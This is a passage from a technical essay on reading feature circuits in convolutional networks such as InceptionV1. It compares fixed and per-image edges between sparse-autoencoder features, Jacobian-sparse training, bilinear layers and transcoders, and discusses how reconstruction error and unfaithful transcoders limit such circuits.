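The sign of feature 2's effect changes when feature 1 has an activity of 0.375. Below that, the first neuron has so little activity for feature 2 to remove that feature 2's excitatory effect through the second neuron is larger.

The effect also depends on feature 2's own strength, so no single number describes this connection, even with everything else in the image held fixed. With feature 1 held at 2, raising feature 2 from 0 to 2 lowers the total from 2.2 to 1.2. The first neuron is then at zero, and raising feature 2 further to 4 increases the total to 1.8.

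### Why features are more exposed than neurons

When a single convolution and its ReLU separate two neurons, a positive weight between them can raise the later neuron's activity or leave it at zero, but never lower it. The later neuron's activity is a single ReLU applied to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

The later feature, by contrast, reads many neurons, each of which has its own ReLU. Its edge is a sum of one term per neuron, and the image determines which terms count. We can compute from the weights alone how far this can go, by adding up the positive terms and the negative terms separately:

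$$P_{ji}(\delta)=\sum_k\max\big(0,\;e'_{jk}\,(W(\delta)d_i)_k\big),\qquad N_{ji}(\delta)=\sum_k\min\big(0,\;e'_{jk}\,(W(\delta)d_i)_k\big).$$

The fixed weight is $P+N$, the sum of its positive and negative terms. With one layer of ReLUs in between, raising the earlier feature by 1 can change the later feature's total by anything from $N$ to $P$. For feature 2 in the example, that range is −0.8 to 0.3. For feature 1 both terms are positive, so the range is 0 to 1.1 and the effect can't be negative. An encoder vector over all of mixed3b has 480 entries, so most edges into such a feature probably contain terms of both signs. Publishing $P$ and $N$ beside each weight would at least identify the edges whose sign can be trusted without looking at images.

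The range also shows that the problem comes from the receiving feature. An edge from a dictionary feature to a single later neuron has only one term, so its sign is as reliable as that of an edge between two neurons.

This protection disappears when several ReLUs lie between two neurons, as with the boundary detectors whose expanded weights cancelled. A similar problem arises in the first two layers, where some conv2d1 neurons combine pairs of conv2d0 edge filters. *An Overview of Early Vision* reports that the two filters in each pair have weights that are negatives of each other. If a conv2d1 neuron weighted both filters in an exact pair equally, multiplying its weights out to the pixels would give zero, because only the ReLUs keep the two filters from cancelling.

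### Edges for one image and averages over many

On a given image, we know which ReLUs are open (have a positive input) and which are closed. Let $g_k(p)$ be 1 if neuron $k$'s ReLU is open at position $p$ and 0 if it is closed. The neuron's output is then exactly $g_k(p)$ times its input. Substituting this into the derivation of the fixed weight gives an edge for this image and position:

$$V_{ji}(\delta;p)=\sum_k e'_{jk}\,g_k(p)\,\big(W(\delta)d_i\big)_k.$$

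The formula removes the terms that pass through closed ReLUs and keeps the rest unchanged. The products $V_{ji}(\delta;p)\,f_i(p+\delta)$, plus the bias and reconstruction error terms, again add up to the later feature's total. The bias and the reconstruction error pass through the same open and closed ReLUs, so the bias term now varies from image to image too.

For a branch with a bottleneck, we need a second set of switches. With $A$ and $B$ as the 1x1 and the larger kernel, as before, and $q_l$ recording whether bottleneck channel $l$ is open, the edge becomes

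$$\sum_k e'_{jk}\,g_k(p)\sum_l B_{kl}(\delta)\,q_l(p+\delta)\,(A\,d_i)_l.$$

In practice, we can get the local edge from the same gradient method as the fixed weight, by leaving the ReLUs and pooling steps in place and taking the gradient on one image. (Where the path includes the normalization step, the gradient still describes small changes, but the contributions no longer add up exactly.)

The local edge splits up the total that the network computed, but it doesn't always predict the effect of removing a feature, because removal can open or close ReLUs. In the middle row of the table above, with both features present, the first neuron is closed and feature 2's local edge is +0.3. Removing feature 2 reopens that neuron and raises the total from 0.45 to 0.55, so the local edge is positive even though feature 2 lowers the total. Averaging the local edge over every strength of feature 2 from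 0 to 1 fixes this. The first neuron is open for half of that range, so the average is $0.5\times(-0.5)+0.5\times0.3=-0.1$, which matches the table. Computing the average takes several gradient calculations instead of one.

To recover a single weight per pair, we can average the local edges over a dataset. It makes sense to use only positions where the earlier feature is active, since the edge carries nothing elsewhere. If $\pi_{k\mid i}(\delta)$ is the share of those positions where neuron $k$'s ReLU is open, the average is

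$$\bar V_{ji}(\delta)=\sum_k e'_{jk}\,\pi_{k\mid i}(\delta)\,\big(W(\delta)d_i\big)_k.$$

Suppose feature 2 occurs alone 90% of the time and together with feature 1 at strength 2 the other 10%. Its averaged edge is $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times(-0.5)=0.22$. This describes its usual effect better than −0.5 does, but it hides the occasions when the feature inhibits. An edge that is strongly positive on half the images and strongly negative on the rest could average to zero and be left out of the diagram. Also reporting the spread of the local edges would reveal such cases.

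Like the activity-based rankings of edges, the averaged edge depends on the choice of images, in this case through $\pi_{k\mid i}$. The fixed weight is independent of the images and remains the right description wherever the relevant ReLUs stay open. It therefore seems sensible to use the fixed weight to propose an edge and the local edges to check whether its effect on real images matches the weight's sign.

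### Fitting the connections instead

Another option is to ignore the network's weights and learn the connections from activity. One records the earlier features' activities $f$ and the later features' activities $f'$ on many inputs, then looks for a matrix $M$ that makes

$$\lVert f'-Mf\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j,i}|M_{ji}|$$

small on average. The penalty pushes most entries of $M$ towards zero, so each later feature ends up as a short weighted sum of earlier ones.

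In an informal experiment on Pythia-70m, a small language model, a linear map from the features before a layer's nonlinear part predicted most features after it about as well as a small neural network did. The map predicted one later feature as 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". It predicted another as 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for the same words after a quotation, so this later feature responded to "said" when no quotation came before it. The worst exceptions were mostly features that were extremely active at the start of a text or at its first punctuation mark.

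These sums are easy to read, but they describe correlations. In the worked example, suppose again that feature 2 always appears at strength 1, either alone or with feature 1 at strength 2. The later totals are 0.3 and 1.7. Without a sparsity penalty, a linear fit gives feature 1 a weight of 0.7 and feature 2 a weight of 0.3, which predicts both cases exactly but misses the inhibition. For feature 1 alone at strength 2, the fit predicts 1.4, whereas the network computes 2.2. The data never contained that case, so the fit's error on the data would not reveal the mistake.

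### Training the dictionaries for sparse connections

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries so that fewer of the edges between them matter, instead of correcting the edges after training. They worked on the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) inside a transformer layer. The MLP consists of two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them, and they used one TopK dictionary for its input and another for its output.

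The matrix of derivatives of the later features with respect to the earlier ones is called the Jacobian. Its entries have the same form as the local edges above, for an MLP with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$J_{ji}=\sum_k (e'_j W_2)_k\;\phi'(z_k)\;(W_1 d_i)_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the input to hidden neuron $k$ and $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity there. The models use a smoothed version of the ReLU, so the switch can take intermediate values. Farnik and colleagues set the entry to zero unless both features are active, then add a penalty on the Jacobian to the two reconstruction errors:

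$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{K^2}\sum_{j,i}|J_{ji}|.$$

Storing a full Jacobian for each token in a typical training batch would require about a trillion entries. But with 32 active features on each side, at most $32^2=1{,}024$ entries per token can be nonzero, and a hand-derived formula computes them quickly. Training a pair of dictionaries with the penalty took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

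Farnik and colleagues report far fewer large Jacobian entries than between ordinary SAEs. At a well-chosen $\lambda$, reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the features scored about the same on how well another language model could explain them. When they repeated the experiment on transformers with random weights, the Jacobians were much less sparse than in trained models and the penalty made less difference. This suggests that the penalty's effect depends on structure the model has learned, and that it doesn't merely shrink the entries of any Jacobian.

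They then tested how well the local edge predicts the effect of a large change. They subtracted 1 from an earlier feature's activity, which had a median of 2.5, and measured the change in a later feature. In one layer of Pythia-410m, the Jacobian entry nearly matched the size of the change for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the later feature's activity was a straight-line function of the earlier feature's in 88% of pairs. In another 10%, it followed a straight line on one side of a threshold and was zero on the other. Most failed predictions came from pairs close to such a threshold, where a modest change can switch the later feature off.

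These numbers are encouraging, but they don't rule out the sign change, because each test varies one feature and holds the others fixed. In the worked example, feature 2's effect is a straight line with slope 0.3 when feature 1 is absent, and one with slope −0.5 over the range from 0 to 5 when feature 1 has an activity of 6. Both would count as linear. A fixed weight is justified only if the slope also stays the same when the other features change.

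Farnik and colleagues report in an appendix that, across feature pairs in Pythia-410m, the median average size of an edge is 0.00068 and the median standard deviation across tokens is 0.00026. In two smaller models, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the average size. This suggests that many edges vary moderately and keep their sign. However, the median pair was active together on only two to six tokens, depending on the model, which is too few to measure its spread well. The statistics also leave out every token on which the earlier feature switched the later one off.

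There are other reasons not to assume the same for InceptionV1. The share of straight-line functions was noticeably lower with ordinary SAEs, the kind researchers have trained on that network. An MLP has one nonlinearity between its input and output, while a mixed3b feature comes after two layers of ReLUs and a pooling branch. The training method should also work for a convolution. With 32 active features per position and a 5x5 window, each later position would have up to 25,600 nonzero entries to penalize.

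A sparse edge doesn't necessarily show how the model builds something new. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m links two features that both respond just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "isn't", so the MLP seems mostly to pass along the same information.

### Replacing the ReLU with a product

The most direct solution is to build a network without ReLUs. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to the same input and multiplies the results. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) developed a convolutional version in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* and tested it in agents that play video games.

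Let $X$ be all the activity inside the kernel's window, written as one long vector, and let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the two filters for neuron $k$. Leaving out biases, the neuron computes

$$(u_k\cdot X)(v_k\cdot X)=X^{\top}Q_kX,\qquad Q_k=\tfrac12\big(u_kv_k^{\top}+v_ku_k^{\top}\big).$$

To find what drives a later direction $e'$, we sum the matrices $Q_k$, weighted by the components of $e'$, to get $Q=\sum_k e'_kQ_k$. Oozeer and colleagues then split $Q$ into eigenvectors $q_r$, which they call eigenfilters, and eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, so that the direction's total is $\sum_r\lambda_r(q_r\cdot X)^2$. Each eigenfilter has the shape of a convolution filter, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether it excites or inhibits the later direction.

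The formula also works for dictionary features. If $D_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector placed at one offset in the window, the later total contains a term $f_if_{i'}\,D_i^{\top}Q\,D_{i'}$ for each pair of features. Because the weights are fixed and there are no switches, the weights alone determine how one feature's effect depends on another.

For a small example, take one neuron whose two filters are the rows of the earlier matrix $W$. It computes

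$$(x_1-x_2)(0.5x_1+0.5x_2)=0.5\,x_1^2-0.5\,x_2^2.$$

With feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 3 at strength 1, the input is $(2.6,0.8)$ and the output is 3.06. This output is exactly the sum of 2 from feature 1 alone, −0.14 from feature 3 alone and 1.2 from the two together. A circuit that draws one edge from each earlier feature to each later one can't represent the 1.2. To include it, every edge into a later feature would have to start from two earlier features. With 2,048 earlier features, there are about 2.1 million such pairs for each later feature, before counting offsets.

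Oozeer and colleagues trained bilinear and ReLU versions of a simplified game-playing network on four games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. On the easy setting, the only one they used, the bilinear version matched the ReLU version and sometimes did better. In a game where a mouse searches a maze for cheese, they trained a linear classifier to detect cheese at one particular position and traced its main direction back through the preceding bilinear layer. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese but also to other patterns, and the strongest negative one subtracted much of the response to those other patterns. The classifier's direction acts as an encoder vector, so this is close to reading a feature's incoming circuit without ignoring a nonlinearity.

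Their ablation that keeps two eigenfilters per neuron removes nothing, because $Q_k$ comes from only two filters and so never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues. It therefore had to preserve the agent's full performance, as they report. In a real test, which kept only one eigenfilter per neuron throughout the network, the agent still solved the maze but took longer. Their result is stronger in the final fully connected layer, where each action's matrix has many nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping only the largest one for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100% in the mazes.

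The bilinear agents still use max pooling between some layers, so the exact formula covers one layer at a time. It also applies only to networks trained with bilinear layers from the start. InceptionV1's weights were trained with ReLUs, so replacing the ReLUs with products afterwards would produce a different network.

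## Dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation

For a network that already has ReLUs, one can instead train a sparse model, called a transcoder, to imitate one of its layers. The transcoder then contains the ReLUs and pooling steps that complicated the edges between SAE features, and the weight from a feature in one transcoder to a feature in the next is a plain dot product. But these weights describe the transcoder, which may compute its output differently from the layer.

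### Predicting the output instead of copying the input

An SAE takes an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder takes a layer's input $x$ and tries to return the layer's output $y$. The two can otherwise have the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty. If $\hat y$ is the decoder's output, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k(x).$$

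A transcoder feature's encoder vector is therefore a direction in the layer's input, and its decoder vector is a direction in the layer's output.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on the MLPs of language models and worked out how to read circuits from them. An active feature $i$ adds $f_i\,d_i$ to the transformer's running total, and a feature $j$ in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the total with its own encoder vector $e'_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is then

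$$\underbrace{f_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\times\underbrace{(e'_j\cdot d_i)}_{\text{the same for every input}}.$$

Only the later encoder's bias and threshold come after this. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the second factor would be a derivative through all the MLP's neurons, which changes from input to input. (The formula ignores the normalization before each MLP, which researchers usually treat as a fixed rescaling. Contributions that travel through attention need another factor, which does depend on the input.)

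Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature causes a later one to activate, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature would fail to have this effect in other sentences. The fixed weights show directly whether the English feature would have the same effect, and which other inputs could cancel the effect.

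To test the method, the researchers tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They traced the largest contributions backwards and found features for semicolons at the current token, and for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations, and the examples that activate it most confirmed this. I find this more convincing than most circuit diagrams because the researchers based their guess on the connections, and the examples could have contradicted it.

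They also compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced one MLP's output with each dictionary's output and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models. The comparison may somewhat favour transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both.

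Raters who didn't know which dictionary a feature came from found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, too small a difference to show that either kind is more interpretable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output alongside the sparse features. This map doesn't depend on the input, so the weights stay fixed, but it gives earlier features a second path to later layers, which a circuit diagram has to include.

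### The convolutional case

Suppose we want a transcoder for mixed3b. Its input is the map of mixed3a activation vectors $x(p)$ and its target is the map of mixed3b vectors $y(p)$. One output position depends on a 5x5 window of the input, so each feature needs an encoder vector for every offset in that window:

$$f_k(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_k+\sum_{\delta}e_k(\delta)\cdot x(p+\delta)\Big),\qquad \hat y(p)=b+\sum_k f_k(p)\,d_k.$$

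The encoder is a 5x5 convolution and the decoder is a 1x1 convolution. All the spatial structure is in the encoder.

Now put a second transcoder on the next layer, with primes on its vectors and biases. It reads $y$, which equals $\hat y$ plus the first transcoder's error. As with SAEs, substituting splits the later feature's total into a constant, an error term and a weighted sum over earlier features, but the weight is now

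$$V_{ji}(\delta)=e'_j(\delta)\cdot d_i.$$

The edge is still a small grid, so we can ask whether windows matter above wheels. But the formula no longer contains the network's matrix $W(\delta)$, so training has to build the later layer's computation into $e'_j(\delta)$.

In the earlier example with a sign change, a layer computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ with two neurons, and feature 2, with decoder vector $(0,1)$, sometimes excited the later feature and sometimes inhibited it. A transcoder with one feature per neuron reproduces this layer exactly, and its features apply the ReLUs. Its features are A, with encoder vector $(1,-1)$, and B, with encoder vector $(0.5,0.5)$. Feature 2 then has a weight of −1 to A and 0.5 to B, while A and B have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 to the later feature.

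If feature 2 is active alone at strength 1, A stays inactive and the later total rises by $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. If feature 1 is already active at strength 2, adding feature 2 at strength 1 lowers A from 2 to 1, and the total changes by $-0.8+0.3=-0.5$. These effects are the same as before, but the weights stay fixed because the switch is now in a node, A, where a reader can see it, instead of in the edge.

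How much of InceptionV1 this covers depends on where the transcoder's input begins.

| Operation | Where it ends up |
| --- | --- |
| Bottleneck and output ReLUs | Inside the transcoder |
| Max pooling within a block | Inside the transcoder |
| Max pooling between blocks | Inside, if the transcoder reads the map before pooling |
| Local response normalization | Inside, if the transcoder reads the map before normalization |
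| Threshold or TopK in the later encoder | Still between the two sets of features |

A transcoder needs a much larger encoder if its input comes from before a pooling step. A transcoder from mixed3b to mixed4a has to cover an 11x11 window, because each position in mixed4a's 5x5 window is pooled from a 3x3 patch of the finer grid. Each feature would have $121\times480=58{,}080$ encoder weights.

Having an operation inside the transcoder doesn't guarantee that the transcoder computes it accurately. A transcoder has only one layer of ReLUs, while the pooling branch, for example, takes a maximum over nine positions. For two nonnegative activities, the maximum is easy, since

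$$\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),$$

so one feature can read $b$ and another can read the difference. With three or more positions, no single layer of ReLUs is exact. Each ReLU bends along an entire plane such as $a=b$, while the maximum bends there only when $a$ and $b$ are larger than everything else. The transcoder can only approximate, presumably by spending more features.

Training a transcoder would also take more data per example. An SAE on mixed3b needs 480 numbers for each sampled position, while a transcoder needs those 480 as its target and another 6,400 as its input.

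In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained what they call a transcoder on one layer of a convolutional model from the DINOv3 family. They did not draw circuits, but used its features to test a method for generating natural-looking images that strongly activate a feature. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave these images 2.92 for how clearly they conveyed a shared concept, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two other methods. Such images could help with labelling the nodes of a circuit.

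Zhou and colleagues describe their transcoder as a variant of the SAE, so the name can mislead. A dictionary trained to reconstruct its own input is an SAE in the sense used here, even if its encoder is a convolution. The dot product $e'_j(\delta)\cdot d_i$ between two such dictionaries leaves out the layer between them. Anyone reusing a published dictionary for circuits should check which activation vector its decoder predicts.

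### Transcoders in vision transformers

The measured results for images come from transformers, which cut an image into patches and process one vector ("token") per patch. Many also have a class token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with the image encoder of CLIP, which can also match images to text. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to its own layer's output and to the output of every later layer. If $z_i$ lists the feature activities in layer $i$, the prediction for layer $j$ is

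$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_i\,D^{i\to j},$$

where $D^{i\to j}$ holds the decoder vectors from layer $i$ to layer $j$. This lets one feature stand for something that the network keeps passing along, instead of needing a copy in each layer.

Their main dictionaries allowed 128 active features per token. Averaged over layers, the predictions mostly accounted for between 89% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The researchers then swapped the predictions in for the real outputs and measured CLIP's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. These are the figures for the model with larger patches:

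| MLPs replaced | Class token only | All tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last two | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last nine | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All twelve | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing only the class token's MLP outputs is a mild test, because the original network still computes all the patches that the class token reads. A convolutional network like InceptionV1 has no class token, and its positions are more like patches, so the right-hand column is a better guide to what might happen there. It shows errors building up over many layers. In the model with smaller patches, though, replacing everything with the best dictionary's outputs reduced accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%. Ordinary transcoders, which write to one layer each, did about as well as cross-layer ones.

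Chatzoudis and colleagues also estimated how much each earlier layer contributed to the final layer's MLP output. On the ImageNet classes, removing the top-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions left it at 80.5%. They take this as evidence that the ranking is faithful. The results on the other two datasets are less convincing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.7% without the top layer's contribution and to 60.0% with only the top four, and on COCO neither change made much difference. The contributions are totals for whole layers, so the experiment doesn't test edges between individual features.

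Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced individual features in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They asked how a vision model recognizes an icon for something abstract, such as anger, and suspected that it relies on concrete stand-ins, such as fire. They trained a transcoder with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP and of DINOv2, another vision transformer. For each image, they computed the edge between two features as the earlier feature's activation times the later feature's sensitivity to it.

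In the resulting circuits, features for colours and shapes dominate, and features for objects make up a growing share in later layers. To check the links, three annotators judged 300 pairs, each consisting of an important intermediate concept and a target. Among the pairs on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a recognizable relation, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs. Adding noise to the features on the strongest paths could cut the probability of the correct answer roughly sevenfold, while adding noise to random features had a far smaller effect.

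So the strongest paths matter to the prediction, but I'm less sure that the diagrams are as readable as they look. Each transcoder allows 1,024 active features per token, which is more than the 768 numbers in the vector it reads. The labelling method also removes any concept that isn't in the image, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled only "red" when there is no circle. And the circuits discard inhibition by keeping only positive edges, and spatial layout by averaging activities over patches. Those were the two things that made the kernels in InceptionV1 informative.

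*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. Holding the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for one input makes the contributions add up exactly, apart from constants. A graph for one image feature typically had about 10,000 nodes, because each feature counts as a separate node at each position. Summing over positions reduced this about tenfold, but the researchers note that it can hide contributions that cancel. Convolutional circuits allow a better way to merge positions. The weight between two features depends only on the offset between their positions, so one could keep a single grid of weights, indexed by offset, for each pair of features.

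### Making the edges themselves sparse

Ordinary transcoders have few active features but many connections. The training loss doesn't penalize a feature for depending slightly on thousands of earlier ones, and many weak connections can add up to a large effect.

An early-stage experiment on Pythia-70m tried to prevent this by training cross-layer transcoders, together with SAEs for the attention layers, to use few connections. It multiplies each feature-to-feature weight by a learned switch that is either 0 or 1:

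$$\tilde V_{ji}=M_{ji}V_{ji},\qquad M_{ji}\in\{0,1\}.$$

A penalty on the switches turns most of them off. The network of features then has to run on the remaining connections, using attention patterns and normalization factors taken from the original model. This is stricter than the Jacobian penalty of Farnik and colleagues, which allows a feature to depend on a different small set of inputs for each token. Here two features are either always or never connected, so someone could read the circuit without choosing an input or a cutoff.

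Reconstruction improved as the experiment allowed more connections. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections looked sensible, but that is still a lot of connections to read. Many features also stopped activating during training, which hurt reconstruction, and the experiment didn't compare its circuits with those from the simpler method of taking the largest weights between ordinary dictionaries.

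Even with better training, the number of edges might still depend on how finely the dictionary divides things up, even if the network's own computation is simple. For example, if a dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each of them. In a convolutional network, one would also have to decide whether to use one switch for a whole grid or one for each offset. A switch for each offset could remove stray weights from a curve-shaped kernel, but it could also delete the weak entries that show where the curve ends.

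### A different way to get the same output

The main objection to transcoders is that they can match a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same result. A transcoder could have zero reconstruction error on its training data and still have misleading weights.

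Here is a small made-up case. A layer has a wheel neuron and a window neuron and passes each one through a ReLU unchanged. In the training images, each is either 0 or 1, and they sometimes occur together. The obvious transcoder has one feature for each. But this one is also exact on all the training images:

| Feature | Total before the ReLU | Decoder vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel without window | $x_1-2x_2$ | $(1,0)$ |
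| Window without wheel | $x_2-2x_1$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Both | $\sqrt2\,(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ |

When both are present, the obvious transcoder has two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. The alternative has one feature at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The two have equal penalties on the other images, so the alternative has the lower total sparsity penalty. Its weights seem to show wheels inhibiting a window feature, though the wheel neuron has no effect on the window neuron in the real layer.

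This could easily matter in practice, because transcoders are very flexible. A transcoder for mixed3b with 3,840 features would have about 26 million weights, while the block it imitates has about 390,000. It would also have fewer nonlinear steps than the block, so it couldn't copy the block's steps one by one even if training favoured that.

Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent computations that span several layers. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this in a toy network with a known circuit.

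Suppose a network multiplies four inputs, each 1 or −1, by first computing $ab$ and $cd$ and then multiplying the results. A cross-layer transcoder could have one first-layer feature for each of the 16 possible inputs. Each feature would write the correct values of $ab$ and $cd$ to the first layer's output and the correct final product to the second's. Only one feature would be active at a time, which is as sparse as possible, but the circuit diagram would not show $ab$ being multiplied by $cd$. This shortcut would be a particular problem in vision circuits, where researchers usually want to know how the network gets from edges to curves to objects.

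One reply is to use a separate transcoder for each layer. Each takes the network's real input to its layer and has to predict that layer's real output, so a shortcut can't skip the steps in between. A transcoder can still misdescribe what happens within its layer, as in the wheel example.

A second reply is that we can test the weights by intervening on the network. In the wheel example, if we raise the wheel neuron from 1 to 1.1 and keep the window neuron at 1, the real layer's output changes to $(1.1,1)$, but the alternative transcoder predicts $(1.1,1.1)$. For InceptionV1, we could ablate a single feature in the real mixed3a map and compare the actual change in mixed3b's output with the change the transcoder predicts. This tests the connections, whereas measuring accuracy after replacement mostly tests the outputs on ordinary images. We could also penalize the mismatch between actual and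 predicted changes during training, though this would take more computing time.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software for similar interventions in language models. It sets a feature to a chosen value and returns the model's new output and the new activities of the other transcoder features.

Some of the evidence from FLUX.1 comes from a similar test. When Mazur and colleagues changed a feature, they used a transcoder only for the MLP that contained it, and the original network computed everything afterwards. In one set of experiments, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour regardless of the prompt. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active with the target. These results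 are hard to explain if the graph describes only the transcoders, but they support the graph's choice of features more than the size of any particular edge.

Interventions are a better test when they include unusual inputs, because the alternative transcoder in the wheel example imitates the layer perfectly on usual ones. This is a concern for Ding and colleagues' circuits, since they trained their transcoders on ImageNet photographs and then traced circuits on icons. The same concern arose in Dunefsky and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. One transcoder feature boosted all two-digit years about equally, and the model did better at the task when they removed it.

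Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the transcoder takes the same internal steps as the layer, because two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. That may be acceptable for many purposes. For example, to show that curves in one layer increase activation along a circle direction in the next, it is enough that the real block responds as the transcoder's weights predict. But those weights can't show how the block's own neurons produce that response, so explaining that requires studying the original convolution weights and ReLUs.

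## What reconstruction error leaves out of a feature circuit

In the projection between two SAEs, part of the later feature's total comes from the earlier layer's reconstruction error. If $g_j(\delta)=W(\delta)^{\top}e'_j$ is the direction that later feature $j$ reads at offset $\delta$, this part is

$$r_j(p)=\sum_{\delta}g_j(\delta)\cdot\varepsilon(p+\delta).$$

No edge accounts for $r_j$, so a later feature can become active, or stay silent, for reasons that the circuit doesn't show.

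### How errors add up over a kernel

Researchers usually measure a dictionary's accuracy by its explained variance. If a dictionary explains 90%, the remaining 10% is a share of the squared length, so the error is typically $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ times as long as the centred activation vector. If the error is uncorrelated with the part that the features reproduce, it is about a third as long as that part.

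A 5x5 kernel adds up errors from 25 positions. Suppose the later feature reads the same direction at every offset. If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum is typically $\sqrt{25}=5$ times as large as one error. If they are identical, it is 25 times as large. The features' contributions also add up over this window, so the table gives the summed error relative to the features' summed contribution, assuming a ratio of one third at each position.

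| Features' contributions | Errors independent | Errors identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent across positions | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Identical across positions | 0.07 | 0.33 |

In the worst case, the unexplained input is larger than all the input the edges account for. Real kernels differ from this simple case because their weights vary with the offset. For example, if a kernel's weights sum to zero, identical errors across positions cancel. Errors at neighbouring positions are probably correlated because those positions see overlapping parts of the image, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this correlation for a dictionary in a convolutional network.

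The unexplained share also grows as we trace a circuit back through more layers. If features account for 80% of the input at each of four steps, they account for only $0.8^4\approx41\%$ across all four.

### A small error in an important direction

Explained variance gives the most weight to directions in which the earlier layer varies most, but a later feature may depend on a different direction. Suppose the earlier layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances 9 and 1, and the dictionary reproduces the first perfectly and misses the second. The dictionary explains 90% of the variance. If a later feature reads the direction $g=(0.1,1)$, the first neuron contributes $0.01\times9=0.09$ to the variance of the feature's input, and the second contributes 1. The dictionary therefore accounts for only $0.09/1.09\approx8\%$ of that variance, and the most important edge into the feature is missing.

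This suggests reporting a separate figure for each later feature,

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{var}(r_j)}{\mathrm{var}(s_j)},$$

where $s_j$ is the feature's total before its ReLU. The figure would show which parts of a diagram to distrust, at the cost of running some images through the network.

In language models, there is some evidence that SAE errors lie in directions that affect the model's predictions. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found that replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction changed the predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. A commenter objected that random directions are a poor baseline because most of them have little effect on the model. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in follow-up work the gap disappeared when researchers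 instead moved the vector along the difference between two real activation vectors. So SAE errors may be no more disruptive than ordinary changes of the same size, but treating them as random noise would underestimate their effect.

### Weak inputs

The sparsity penalty removes weak activity first. If a single feature with true strength $a$ is present, its activity $f$ minimizes $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives

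$$f=\max\!\big(0,\;a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

With $\lambda=1$, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Losing small strengths matters more in a convolution because it sums across positions. With a weight of 0.5 at every offset, a strength of 0.4 at all 25 positions contributes 5 to the later total, while a strength of 5 at one position contributes 2.5. The dictionary removes the larger contribution entirely but keeps most of the smaller one.

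Oversampling strong activations, as Gorton and Bozoukov did, makes this more likely. Suppose 90% of positions have activation vectors of length 1 and 10% have vectors of length 10. With uniform sampling, the weak positions supply about 8% of the total squared length in the training data. If we sample in proportion to length, as Gorton did, they supply less than 1%. A dictionary could then reconstruct none of them and still explain 99% of the variance in its training sample. Bozoukov's sample of the ten strongest positions per image may include no weak ones.

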